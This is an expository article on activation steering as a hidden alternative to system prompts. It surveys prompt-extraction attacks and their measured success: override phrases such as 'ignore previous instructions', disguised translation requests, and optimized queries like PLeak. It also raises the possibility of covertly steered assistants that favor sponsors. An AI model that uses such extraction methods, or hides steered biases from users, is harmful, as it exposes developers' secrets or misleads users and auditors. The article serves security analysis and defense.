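# Steering a language model outside its context window: secrecy, resistance to users, and accountability

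## Instructions in the text and instructions in the activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it processes the text so far, called its context window, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and picks the next one. A company that builds a product on such a model usually wants particular behavior from it, such as a formal tone or a refusal to discuss anything but cooking. There are two broad ways to get this without retraining the model. The company can write an instruction into the context window, or it can change the numbers that the model computes while processing the text. The second method, called activation steering, adds no words to the context for anyone to read, including the model.

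The provider runs the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the operator builds an application on the model, and the user talks to it. The provider and operator are often the same company.

### How a system prompt works

The written instruction is normally a system prompt, a text that the provider or operator places in the context before the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and users' opinions of them, describes a chain of command in which the provider's rules outrank the operator's, which outrank the user's. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. The model's earlier answers and the web pages it retrieves are also in the context but rank below the user's messages.

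The model learns to follow that ranking in training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's input as s ⊕ x, the system prompt s joined end to end with the user's message x. Markers separate the two, but the model processes them as a single sequence of tokens.

How does an instruction at the top of that sequence affect an answer hundreds of tokens later? Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and the network's layers revise that vector one after another. The running vector is the token's residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write a layer as two additions, where hᵢ is the residual stream of token number i:

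h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The first addition, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's residual stream. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. Then it adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's stream. The second addition works on each token separately.

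Suppose the system prompt contains the word "formally" and the user asks when a shop opens. As the model prepares the first word of its reply, the query at that position might match the key of "formally" closely enough to give it an attention weight of 0.3. Three tenths of that token's value is then added to the model's internal state at that position. This happens in many attention heads at every layer for each new word. The instruction works because the model can look it up while writing the reply. The same lookup lets the model copy the instruction out, and Cao and colleagues point out that developers cannot remove this ability because the model also needs it to summarize documents.

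### How a steering vector works

The residual stream is one kind of activation, the general name for the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. In its commonest form, steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, whose magnitude sets the strength of the steering and whose sign sets its direction. The remaining layers process h' as if the earlier layers had produced it.

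A toy model with two dimensions shows the effect. The first coordinate is the score for a casual reply, the second is the score for a formal one, and h = (2, 1). The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, so the probability of a formal reply is e¹/(e² + e¹), or 0.27. Adding αv to the stream, with v = (0, 1) and α = 3, gives h' = (2, 4) and raises that probability to e⁴/(e² + e⁴), or 0.88, without changing the context. With α = −3, the stream would be (2, −2) and the probability would fall to 0.02.

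Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, few of them with a neat meaning, and there may be many layers between the addition and the final scores. No formula therefore gives the right coefficient, so practitioners try several. Stronger steering also makes the output less fluent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), which introduced a simple form of the technique, reports a vector that cut a toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101 on one set of prompts while a measure of disfluency rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On a second set of texts, the toxicity score barely changed and disfluency more than doubled.

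In the toy model, steering raises the log odds of a formal reply from −1 to 2, an increase of exactly α. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats the context as evidence for or against a behavior and the steering vector as a change in the model's prior inclination, so their effects add in log odds. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers matched a certain personality, steered it at various strengths, and fitted this formula to the results. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The experiments used yes-or-no questions about a handful of personalities, which are very different from ordinary conversation, but they suggest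 that text and vector change the same quantity and that one can in principle offset the other.

### Where the vector comes from

The usual recipe is a difference of means. Collect examples of the behavior you want and examples of its opposite, run the model on both sets, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h for formal examples) − mean(h for casual examples)

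In two dimensions, if two formal examples give (1, 2) and (3, 4), their mean is (2, 3). If two casual examples give (1, 1) and (3, 3), their mean is (2, 2). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal one gives (0, 1), the vector from the example above. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, at least when the examples match well in everything but tone.

A single pair of contrasting prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* subtracts the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations while it processes a new text. Most later methods average over many pairs. Methods also differ in which text and tokens they use. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes methods that record activations on an instruction alone,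 an instruction with an answer, or an answer alone, and methods that use the last token from those that average over all tokens.

The alternative is to find v by direct optimization. Cao and colleagues do this to replace a particular system prompt. For each of 800 questions, they have the model write one answer with the system prompt and one without it. Then they delete the prompt and adjust v, leaving the weights unchanged, until adding v makes the first kind of answer more probable than it was in the unsteered model and the second kind less probable. They accept the extra work because they think a difference of means poorly captures the complicated, exact demands of a real system prompt.

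Trained vectors perform better than difference of means in at least one broad comparison. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on AxBench, which scores from 0 to 2 how well a method works a given concept into fluent, relevant answers. On one set of concepts for the small Gemma-2-2B model, difference of means scored 0.297 and the paper's own trained vector scored 0.756, although prompting still scored higher on the larger models.

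Prompting and steering are more similar than their procedures suggest, because both change a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference is the prompt's effect, in the same units as the steering term αv. This effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token gives exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. The match is local and weakens as the later token's residual stream moves away from the case for which they built the vector. Steering can also put a model into states that, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*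 (2026), almost surely no prompt produces. The practical difference is that a prompt changes activations through text that stays in the context.

### Soft prompts, fine-tuning and access

A soft prompt falls between an instruction in the text and one in the activations. It is a short series of trained vectors that engineers feed to the model in place of word embeddings, the vectors that normally represent tokens at the input. It occupies positions in the sequence, and later tokens attend to it as they would to words, but it contains no words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector with the nearest real token produces gibberish, which loses the whole performance gain when used as a prompt. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe soft prompts in English. When used as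 prompts themselves, these descriptions kept 32% of the originals' performance on average, so they capture something about the task but are far from equivalent to the soft prompts.

Fine-tuning goes furthest, because it changes the model's weights, and it also removes the instruction from the context. Cao and colleagues considered it for that purpose but objected to the cost, because users had made more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT within two months and keeping a separate model for each was unrealistic. They also worried that a model tuned for one job would get worse at others.

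Steering is closely related to changing a model's weights. A constant vector added at every token acts like an extra bias term in the network, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between small changes to weights and changes to activations, though it may fail when the changes are large. An advantage of steering is that it can be switched off. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit from IBM, sorts methods of control by whether they change the input, the weights, the activations or the final choice of tokens. It classes changes to activations as ephemeral because they exist only while the model runs.

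Anyone can write a prompt, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends text to a provider's servers does not have. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), an add-on for a widely used program that serves language models, keeps the vector, layers and coefficient in a configuration file, and whoever controls the server can override them for a single request. An operator can get the same control by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which makes it the provider as well. A provider can also sell access, as the interpretability company Goodfire did with Ember, a hosted service that opened the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B to outside developers.

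### Who can see what

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them, though some publish part or all of the text. xAI, for instance, posts prompts for its Grok model in a public code repository, so Neumann and colleagues could list the sentences it added and deleted over one week in July 2025. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that the provider's and operator's prompts are layered and that companies usually cannot see each other's, so an operator may not know all the instructions the model receives either.

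| Form of control | User | The model itself | Operator | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | No, unless it leaks | Yes, as text | Its own, seldom the provider's | Yes | After disclosure or a leak |
| Soft prompt | No | As input vectors, with no words to quote | As numbers, if it trained them | As numbers | With access to the vectors |
| Steering vector | No | Not as text | If the provider shares the controls | As numbers, with layer and coefficient | With access to the serving system |
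| Fine-tuned weights | No | Not as text | The training examples, if it supplied them | Weights and training examples | With access to weights and training records |

A user cannot see a hidden system prompt, but the model can read it and might reveal what it says. Neither the user nor the model can read a steering vector, though models sometimes detect one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) cites tests in which Claude models detected injected vectors with low reliability, and shows that training can make much smaller models good at detecting them. Even the provider cannot read a vector the way it reads a sentence, and knows the vector's purpose only from the examples used to make it.

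*AISPA* (2026) proposes that auditors examine system prompts and publicly certify those that meet a standard, which requires a text to examine. According to Camargo (2026) in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a hidden prompt may be recovered through extraction, but an intervention in the activations leaves no such trace. An auditor who sees only answers may establish that an assistant favors one product without being able to tell whether training, a hidden prompt or a steering vector is responsible.

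Supporters of steering see advantages in this lack of text. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot make a model recite a system prompt that is not in its context, and that users cannot overwrite an instruction outside the text they write. Wu and colleagues report that their vectors withstood attacks that made models break written rules. The third claimed benefit is an absence of meta-commentary, in which a model quotes or mentions its own instructions. Wu and colleagues observed that a system prompt placed after the user's message tends to leak into the answer, and a vector has no wording to leak. The objection is that the measures that stop attackers also stop honest users from learning why the assistant answers as it does. Camargo describes an assistant that favors a sponsor's products while appearing to give its own judgment, but presents this only as a possibility, with no evidence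 that any major provider does it. Users already want more openness than they have, even about instructions written in language they can read. Most of the 109 people whom Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted to know about the system prompts behind their conversations.

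## How system prompts are extracted, and what leaks

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its hidden system prompt through ordinary queries, without access to the model's weights or the company's servers. It has worked against most of the applications researchers have tested, which is the strongest practical argument for keeping instructions out of the context window.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

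The attention lookup that lets a model follow its system prompt also lets it copy the prompt into its output. The model needs the same ability for ordinary work, such as quoting a clause from a contract a user has pasted into the chat.

Developers cannot remove a model's ability to copy its system prompt without also removing its ability to copy other text, so they train it to refuse requests for the prompt. Many also write a prohibition into the prompt itself. Both measures can make a leak less likely, but the prompt is still in the context and the model can still copy it. An attacker has to find a request that the model handles as ordinary copying.

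### Kinds of attack

The simplest attack asks for the system prompt outright. An override adds a claim of authority, for example that the user is an auditor or that earlier instructions no longer apply. Recent models often refuse such open requests, so many attacks disguise them. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 83 attack templates and distinguished open requests from those disguised as harmless tasks, such as converting the preceding text to another format. They also distinguished attacks that seek the exact wording from those that seek only the meaning, for instance through a translation. A translated prompt may be almost as useful to a competitor, and a filter that searches answers for the original sentences will miss it.

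Another approach uses a language model's tendency to continue text. System prompts tend to begin with a similar sentence that gives the model a role, so an attacker can supply a likely opening and let the model complete it. If the guess is right, attention at the last guessed word locates the same text in the system prompt and raises the probability of the word that came next there, and each copied word extends the match.

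In an optimized attack, a program searches for the wording of the query. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes PLeak, in which the attacker runs shadow models with known system prompts. The program looks for the message x that makes a full recital of these prompts most probable. Specifically, it maximizes the average of log P(s | s ⊕ x) over many known prompts s, where s ⊕ x is again s joined to x. The attacker then sends this message to a target whose prompt is unknown, hoping it works there too. LeakAgent, a related system, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the queries. An attacker can also spread an extraction over several messages, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

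### A measurement of 1,200 applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and agent-building services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took attack queries from open-source security communities, sent each one ten times to each application, and logged the answers.

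The researchers couldn't see the true prompts, so they needed a way to tell a real leak from an invented prompt. They asked the developer when they could reach one. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten repetitions gave consistent content and two researchers, reviewing the logs separately, both confirmed it. A model that makes up a prompt will usually vary it, so this rule should exclude most invented prompts, though a consistent one could still pass.

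By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms, which the researchers anonymized. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites an earlier study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Such instructions often fail, but we cannot judge how much they help without knowing what share of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one. That share is unknown because the researchers never saw those applications' prompts.

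| What the leaked prompts contained | Share of leaking applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | The application's task and operating rules |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | Names and parameters of tools |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | Private documents |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | Phone numbers and home addresses |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | Keys to paid services |
| Sensitive internal instructions | 0.8% | Rules for resisting attacks on the underlying model |

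Leaks of access secrets, the most dangerous kind, were rare. They appeared in about 17 applications, including a popular travel planner whose prompt contained a working key to a mapping service. Anyone who extracted that prompt could have used the service through the developer's account. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

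Yang and colleagues also tried four written defenses on three small open models. An evaluator model rated how much each answer revealed from 1 to 10, and the averages were between 5.3 and 7.1. PromptKeeper, which checks answers for signs of a leak before the user sees them, lowered the average to about 2.6 on two of the models but only to 5.9 on the third. It also flagged many harmless answers. On Llama-2-7B, the rated quality of ordinary replies was 4.0 out of 10 with PromptKeeper, compared with more than 7 with the written defenses.

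Long prompts are harder to recover in full. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. A standard attack recovered them less faithfully as complexity rose. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving the attacker only the final answer. The researchers then built an attack that reconstructs a prompt section by section. On agents, it recovered the text 12.2% more faithfully, on average, than earlier methods.

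Fidelity scores can be misleading. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the real instruction tells an agent to read the user's calendar. A false reconstruction that forbids this scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, because most of the words are the same, while a rough paraphrase with the right meaning scores 27.

### Attention drift

Why does a written prohibition fail so often? Yang and colleagues looked for an answer in the attention weights of the same three models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 prohibitions and 200 attack queries into 200,000 test cases per model, and had GPT-4.1 sort the results into leaks and refusals. For each case they computed a ratio:

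DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention from the answer's tokens to the prohibition's tokens, and A_adv is the average attention from the answer's tokens to the attack's. A ratio of 0.5 means the two receive equal attention, and a lower ratio means the attack receives more. Leaks tended to have lower ratios than refusals, and the difference was visible from the first token of the answer. The researchers call this shift toward the attack "attention drift".

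They then traced where the gap arises, comparing the average magnitude of four quantities for attack tokens and prohibition tokens:

1. The hidden states, which are the vectors in the residual stream, were nearly equal in magnitude.
2. The keys computed from them differed slightly, in favor of the attack.
3. The attention scores, which are the scaled dot products of those keys with the query of the token being written, showed the first clear gap.
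4. The softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one, widened the gap sharply.

They explain the third step by saying that the query vector reflects what the model is about to write in reply to the user, so the user's words tend to match it best. The fourth step follows from the exponentials in the softmax, which turn differences between scores into ratios between weights. If one attack token scores 2 and one prohibition token scores 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the attack token's score to 4 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05.

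The measured gap in scores was much smaller than in this example. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3.6% of attack tokens and 3.3% of prohibition tokens had scores of zero or more, and those scores averaged 0.73 and 0.63. A difference of 0.1 multiplies a token's weight by only e^0.1, or about 1.1. The averages therefore cannot explain a large gap in the final weights, and a few tokens with unusually high scores presumably account for most of it. Leaving out negative scores is also debatable. Zero is not a natural cutoff, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Hidden states of equal magnitude also need not carry the same information, since they can point in different directions.

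A more basic problem is that the evidence is correlational. Yang and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks, and found less attention to the prohibition in the successful ones. The same pattern would appear if some other computation had already made the model likely to comply, and the drop in attention were only a result of that. Most of the measurements also come from the last layer, where little computation is left for attention to influence. The three models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

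The researchers' defense based on this idea comes closer to testing it experimentally. They kept the system prompt and its prohibition as text, and added a soft prompt trained to draw attention back to the prohibition. On Llama-3.1-8B, the leakage rating fell from 6.1 with a written prohibition alone to 1.4 with the soft prompt added, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped only slightly. But the training also rewarded the model for producing its refusal sentence when attacked, so the improvement cannot be attributed to attention alone.

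Zhang and colleagues have causal evidence of a different kind. They appended a sentence announcing that the model would disclose its prompt, and recorded the probability the model gave each word of that sentence. From these probabilities, a very small classifier could tell attacks from harmless queries in 11 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. Given one attack and one harmless query, it ranked the attack as riskier at least 94% of the time, even for attacks and prompts absent from its training. The researchers then steered a model's activations along a direction associated with leakage, and both the risk score and the amount of leaked text changed accordingly. This shows that changing the activations can influence disclosure, but not that attention to the prohibition is the cause.

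### How the newest models fare

Serpa and colleagues ran the widest test of current models, using the 363 text models available through the marketplace OpenRouter on October 6, 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and a strict order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. The agent could not reach 17 of the models. Of the remaining 346, 296 (86%) revealed the code and 50 did not.

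Most successful extractions used disguised requests. A request for a French translation of the instructions was the first attack to succeed on 116 models, and a request for a simpler English version was the first to succeed on 67. French came first in the sequence and each model left the pool once it leaked, so these counts do not show that French works better than other languages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which powered the attacking agent, was among the models that leaked.

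The 50 models that did not leak include many of the strongest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their predecessors GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 all leaked, as did the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Toward the end of the campaign, the researchers concentrated on the models that had not yet leaked, and roughly 2,700 more conversations produced only one more leak. This suggests that the leading developers have made real progress, and that a leak rate near 90% no longer describes the best models.

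It is harder to say how much progress this represents. A captured code proves that a model can leak, but a model that resisted these particular attacks might still leak under others. The test also counted only exact copies, so an encoded or partial leak would not count. A short code that the prompt explicitly labels as secret is probably easier to guard than several pages of instructions, most of which the model has to act on in front of the user.

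A model can leak information from its context even when it refuses every request to reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put secret numbers in the contexts of eight proprietary models, which together refused all 160 direct requests for the numbers. The researchers then gave the models unrelated everyday tasks and trained small decoders to predict the number from the answers. The decoders recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Opus.

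The proposed reason is that a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it elsewhere, which leaves a detectable gap in its answers. A longer confidentiality policy made the leak worse. On Opus, the attack's accuracy per digit rose from about 5% with a one-line instruction to 64% with a wordy one, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the attacker must know the length of the number and train a decoder on the same model, and two of the eight models resisted the attack at four digits or more.

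*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a similar effect in fiction. Models wrote stories with a secret word in the system prompt and an instruction not to reveal it, and a guesser then chose between two possible words. The guesser was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. When the instruction was to avoid every association with the word, accuracy fell to 25%, so far below chance that reversing each guess would be right 75% of the time. GPT-5.4's stories revealed much less under the first instruction, with 42% accuracy, but accuracy also fell far below chance under the stricter one. A number or a word is much less than a full system prompt, but in both experiments the secret affected the model's output even though the model never stated it.

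### Whether a system prompt should be secret

Developers usually hide prompts for commercial reasons. Li and colleagues call system prompts a key form of intellectual property, because a rival who extracts one can copy a sophisticated service at almost no cost. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered contained task logic, which supports this argument, at least for applications that consist of little besides a prompt. The argument is weaker for coding products such as Cursor and Devin, whose customers are also paying for the model, the tools and the interface. Serpa and colleagues note that strangers have extracted these products' prompts and posted them in public repositories. There is little direct evidence of commercial harm, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores do not measure how useful a stolen prompt is to the thief.

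The second reason is security. Nayan and colleagues argue that an exposed prompt can weaken safety controls and help an attacker plan the next step. Li and colleagues measure the benefit to the attacker as a later attack's success rate with the extracted prompt minus its success rate without it. On agents, their extraction method scored 30.5% higher on this measure than earlier methods, so a more accurate copy of the prompt does seem to help an attacker more.

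OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, agrees that a leaked prompt can help attackers, but its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. By OWASP's reasoning, if a customer learns of the limit and gets around it, the fault is that the bank relied on the language model to enforce it. OWASP also advises keeping passwords and keys in systems that the model cannot read directly. It adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application, even if the exact wording never leaks.

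OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on August 3. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else in the context that users cannot see. It recommends designing every application on the assumption that users can discover all of this.

A company can follow that advice and still prefer to keep its prompt private, as it would a trade secret. But the advice weakens the security argument for steering. If a transaction limit belongs in ordinary software that applies it every time, moving it from a system prompt into a steering vector doesn't solve the problem, because the model would still not enforce it every time. The commercial argument is stronger, mainly for developers whose product is little more than its prompt. They have a reason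 to want a replacement for the text, while companies such as xAI publish their prompts.

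## Replacing a system prompt with a vector

Developers whose product is little more than a system prompt want the model to behave as the prompt directs without exposing its text. Cao and colleagues propose SysVec, which converts an entire system prompt into a single steering vector and then deletes the prompt. In their tests, this roughly halved a leakage score and barely reduced the model's usefulness. When Yang and colleagues tried SysVec on different prompts, it leaked even less but made the model far less useful.

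### The training objective

Cao and colleagues train the vector on pairs of answers written with and without the system prompt. The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a common way of training models on people's choices between two answers. In SysVec nobody does any choosing, because the prompted answer always counts as the better one. The loss to minimize is

L(v) = −E[ log σ( β(r_w − r_l) ) ]

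r_w = log [ p(y_w | x, v) / p(y_w | x) ]

r_l = log [ p(y_l | x, v) / p(y_l | x) ]

where

- x is the user's question, y_w ("win") is the answer written with the system prompt, and y_l ("lose") is the answer written without it;
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model, with no system prompt, gives to the whole answer y, and p(y | x, v) is the same probability with the vector v added at one layer;
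- r_w and r_l therefore measure how much the vector raises or lowers the probability of each answer;
- β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between r_w and r_l;
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
- E is the average over all training examples.

With v = 0, both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If the vector doubles the probability of the prompted answer and halves that of the unprompted answer, the log ratios become 0.69 and −0.69. With β = 1, the loss then falls to −log σ(1.39) = −log 0.8, or 0.22. Training adjusts v to lower the loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, a vector that made both answers less likely could also lower it, if it reduced the unprompted answer's probability by a larger factor.

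The system prompt does not appear in this loss. It affects the vector only through the answers in y_w, so the vector can learn a rule only if the rule applies to some training question. For example, one of the prompts that Cao and colleagues used, for a statistics tutor, tells the model to hold back the hint when a user asks for a practice problem. If no training question asks for a practice problem, the prompted answers won't reflect this rule and the vector can't learn it.

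### Results on five applications

Cao and colleagues took the prompts of five custom versions of ChatGPT from a public collection of leaks. The five were a Dungeons & Dragons game master named Argvor, an assistant with the personality of the video-game character Paimon, an academic writing adviser, a council of Stoic philosophers, and the statistics tutor, which explains everything as if to a five-year-old. The prompts ranged from 261 to 996 tokens. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for each version, 800 for training and 200 for testing.

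The researchers used the open models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the two Llama models, they added the vector at layer 15 of 32 with a steering coefficient of 1 and trained it for 25 passes through the data. Mistral needed a different layer, a coefficient of 2.5 and five passes. On Llama-3-8B, training a vector of 4,096 numbers took an average of 27 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

In a test of leakage under ten attacks, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how closely each output matched the true system prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the average was 5.68 with the text prompt and 2.94 with SysVec. Three defenses that kept the text prompt, such as adding a warning or an example of an attack to refuse, hardly helped, with averages between 5.35 and 5.60. The most effective attack combined an instruction to ignore previous instructions with a likely opening for the system prompt. It scored 8.43 with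 the text prompt and 3.56 with SysVec.

GPT-4o also rated how well the answers to ordinary questions followed the original prompt. Llama-3-8B scored 7.35 with the prompt as text, 7.32 with the vector and 3.49 with neither. A soft prompt trained until it stopped improving scored 6.41, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, scored 5.84. Both were trained only to imitate the prompted answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether SysVec's advantage comes from the vector or from the preference loss.

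On a new test set written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vector scored only 0.08 points below the text prompt for usefulness on Llama-3-8B, but 0.37 points below it on Mistral. With the vector, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 1% of accuracy with the text prompt, whereas LoRA lowered it by about 5%. Cao and colleagues report that the vector also held up better than the text prompt in long conversations.

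They then trained vectors for 20 more prompts. Across all 25, leakage on Llama-3-8B averaged 2.43 with vectors and 5.12 with text. They measured only leakage in this larger test, so the claim that a vector works as well as the text it replaces rests on five prompts, most of which mainly ask for a persona or a tone.

### Why leakage stays above the floor

The lowest possible leakage score is 1, and SysVec leaves no system prompt in the context to repeat. Why does it still score 2.94?

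A vector good enough to replace a prompt carries some of the prompt's content. In one example, a user who isn't attacking the model asks only what a campaign setting is, and the steered game master calls itself Argvor in its answer. Llama-3-8B would hardly have produced that name by chance, so the vector must have supplied it. The answer also gives the 2018 edition of the D&D Basic Rules as its knowledge source. The original prompt includes the file name DnD_BasicRules_2018.pdf and an instruction not to share file names with users.

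Most of the attacks add a request for the prompt to an ordinary question like that one, so a reply in character already gives the judge something to match to the prompt. Nayan and colleagues count a reconstruction as leakage if it has the same meaning as the prompt, even if the wording differs, and by that standard some of these matches are real leakage.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues forced each reply to begin with a sentence announcing the system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, this barely changed average leakage with the text prompt (about 5.1 either way) but lowered it from 2.67 to 1.73 with SysVec. An invented system prompt seems to resemble the real one less than an ordinary in-character reply does.

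GPT-4o's scoring may explain the rest. On Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o gave a score of 4.16 to the outputs from a plain request to repeat the text prompt. But on a separate numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the same outputs scored only 0.17, barely above the 0.14 for SysVec, while an attack that worked well scored 0.78. GPT-4o thus appears to give about 4 out of 10 to outputs that contain little of the prompt. All five prompts also open with the same boilerplate about being a customized version of ChatGPT, so a generic guess is partly right.

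The obvious control is to attack a model that has neither the prompt nor the vector and have the judge score its leakage. Cao and colleagues report that model's usefulness but not its leakage, so their results don't show how much of the 2.94 comes from leaked information about the prompt and how much from the judge scoring too high.

### A second test on fifty prompts

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare defenses. It has 50 task-oriented system prompts from public collections, 200 attacks for each model, and about 100 harmless questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 rated the outputs, using the same instructions Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4o.

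On Llama-3.1-8B, SysVec's leakage was only 1.11, almost the minimum, but its usefulness was 4.36, compared with 7.64 for the text prompt plus a written instruction not to disclose it. Results were similar on the other two models: usefulness was 3.98 with SysVec and 7.29 with text on Llama-2-7B, and 4.13 and 6.64 on Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B had scored 3.49 in Cao and colleagues' test with no system prompt. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the vectors in the second test did very little.

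If so, the low leakage is less impressive than it looks, because a vector that does not encode the name Argvor cannot leak it. The same failure would explain both why the model stopped following its instructions and why attackers learned so little about them.

### Why the two tests disagree

The change of judge is unlikely to explain the gap. Answers written with the text prompt scored 7.35 with GPT-4o in one test and 7.64 with GPT-4.1 in the other, so the newer judge would have to give lower scores to steered answers in particular. Newer versions of the models don't explain the gap either, because both teams used the same version of Llama-2-7B. On that model, Cao and colleagues report a usefulness of 7.80 for the Paimon vector, almost twice what Yang and colleagues found across their 50 prompts.

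The training questions are a more likely explanation. Cao and colleagues had 800 questions written for each application, and their test questions came from the same source. Yang and colleagues state in an appendix that they followed each defense's original settings, but they don't specify the training questions for SysVec. For their own method and a soft-prompt defense, they used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions and other facts. To follow SysVec's original settings, they would have needed 800 tailored questions for each of 50 prompts, or 40,000 in all, and they don't mention collecting them.

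Training SysVec on Llama-3.1-8B took them 29.7 minutes on a slightly newer GPU, close to the original 27, so they probably did a similar amount of training. But if the questions came from TruthfulQA, a vector meant to replace a recipe-writing prompt would have been trained on questions unrelated to recipes. That alone could explain most of the drop in usefulness.

Yang and colleagues instead blame the complexity of real prompts. SysVec and soft prompts both rely on a finite set of examples to capture what a prompt does, and they argue that this fails for prompts with many roles, rules and exceptions. The argument is plausible, since a persona affects nearly every sentence and a rule about hints affects very few. But Yang and colleagues don't report how long or complex the LeakBench prompts are. One of Cao and colleagues' own prompts, the Stoic council, is 996 tokens long and contains rules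 as specific as asking only one question at a time.

A vector's size is probably not the obstacle. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound for a soft prompt of k vectors with d numbers each. If every number lies between −R and R, and the optimizer can tell two values apart only when they differ by at least η, then a soft prompt that can stand in for any of |S| different system prompts needs

kd ≥ log |S| / log(2R/η)

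They use this to explain why replacing a prompt takes longer to train than adding to it. The same calculation applies to a single steering vector, with k = 1 and d = 4,096. If each number could take only 16 distinguishable values, the vector could hold 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bits. English text carries very roughly five bits per token, so even the Stoic prompt needs only about 5,000 bits.

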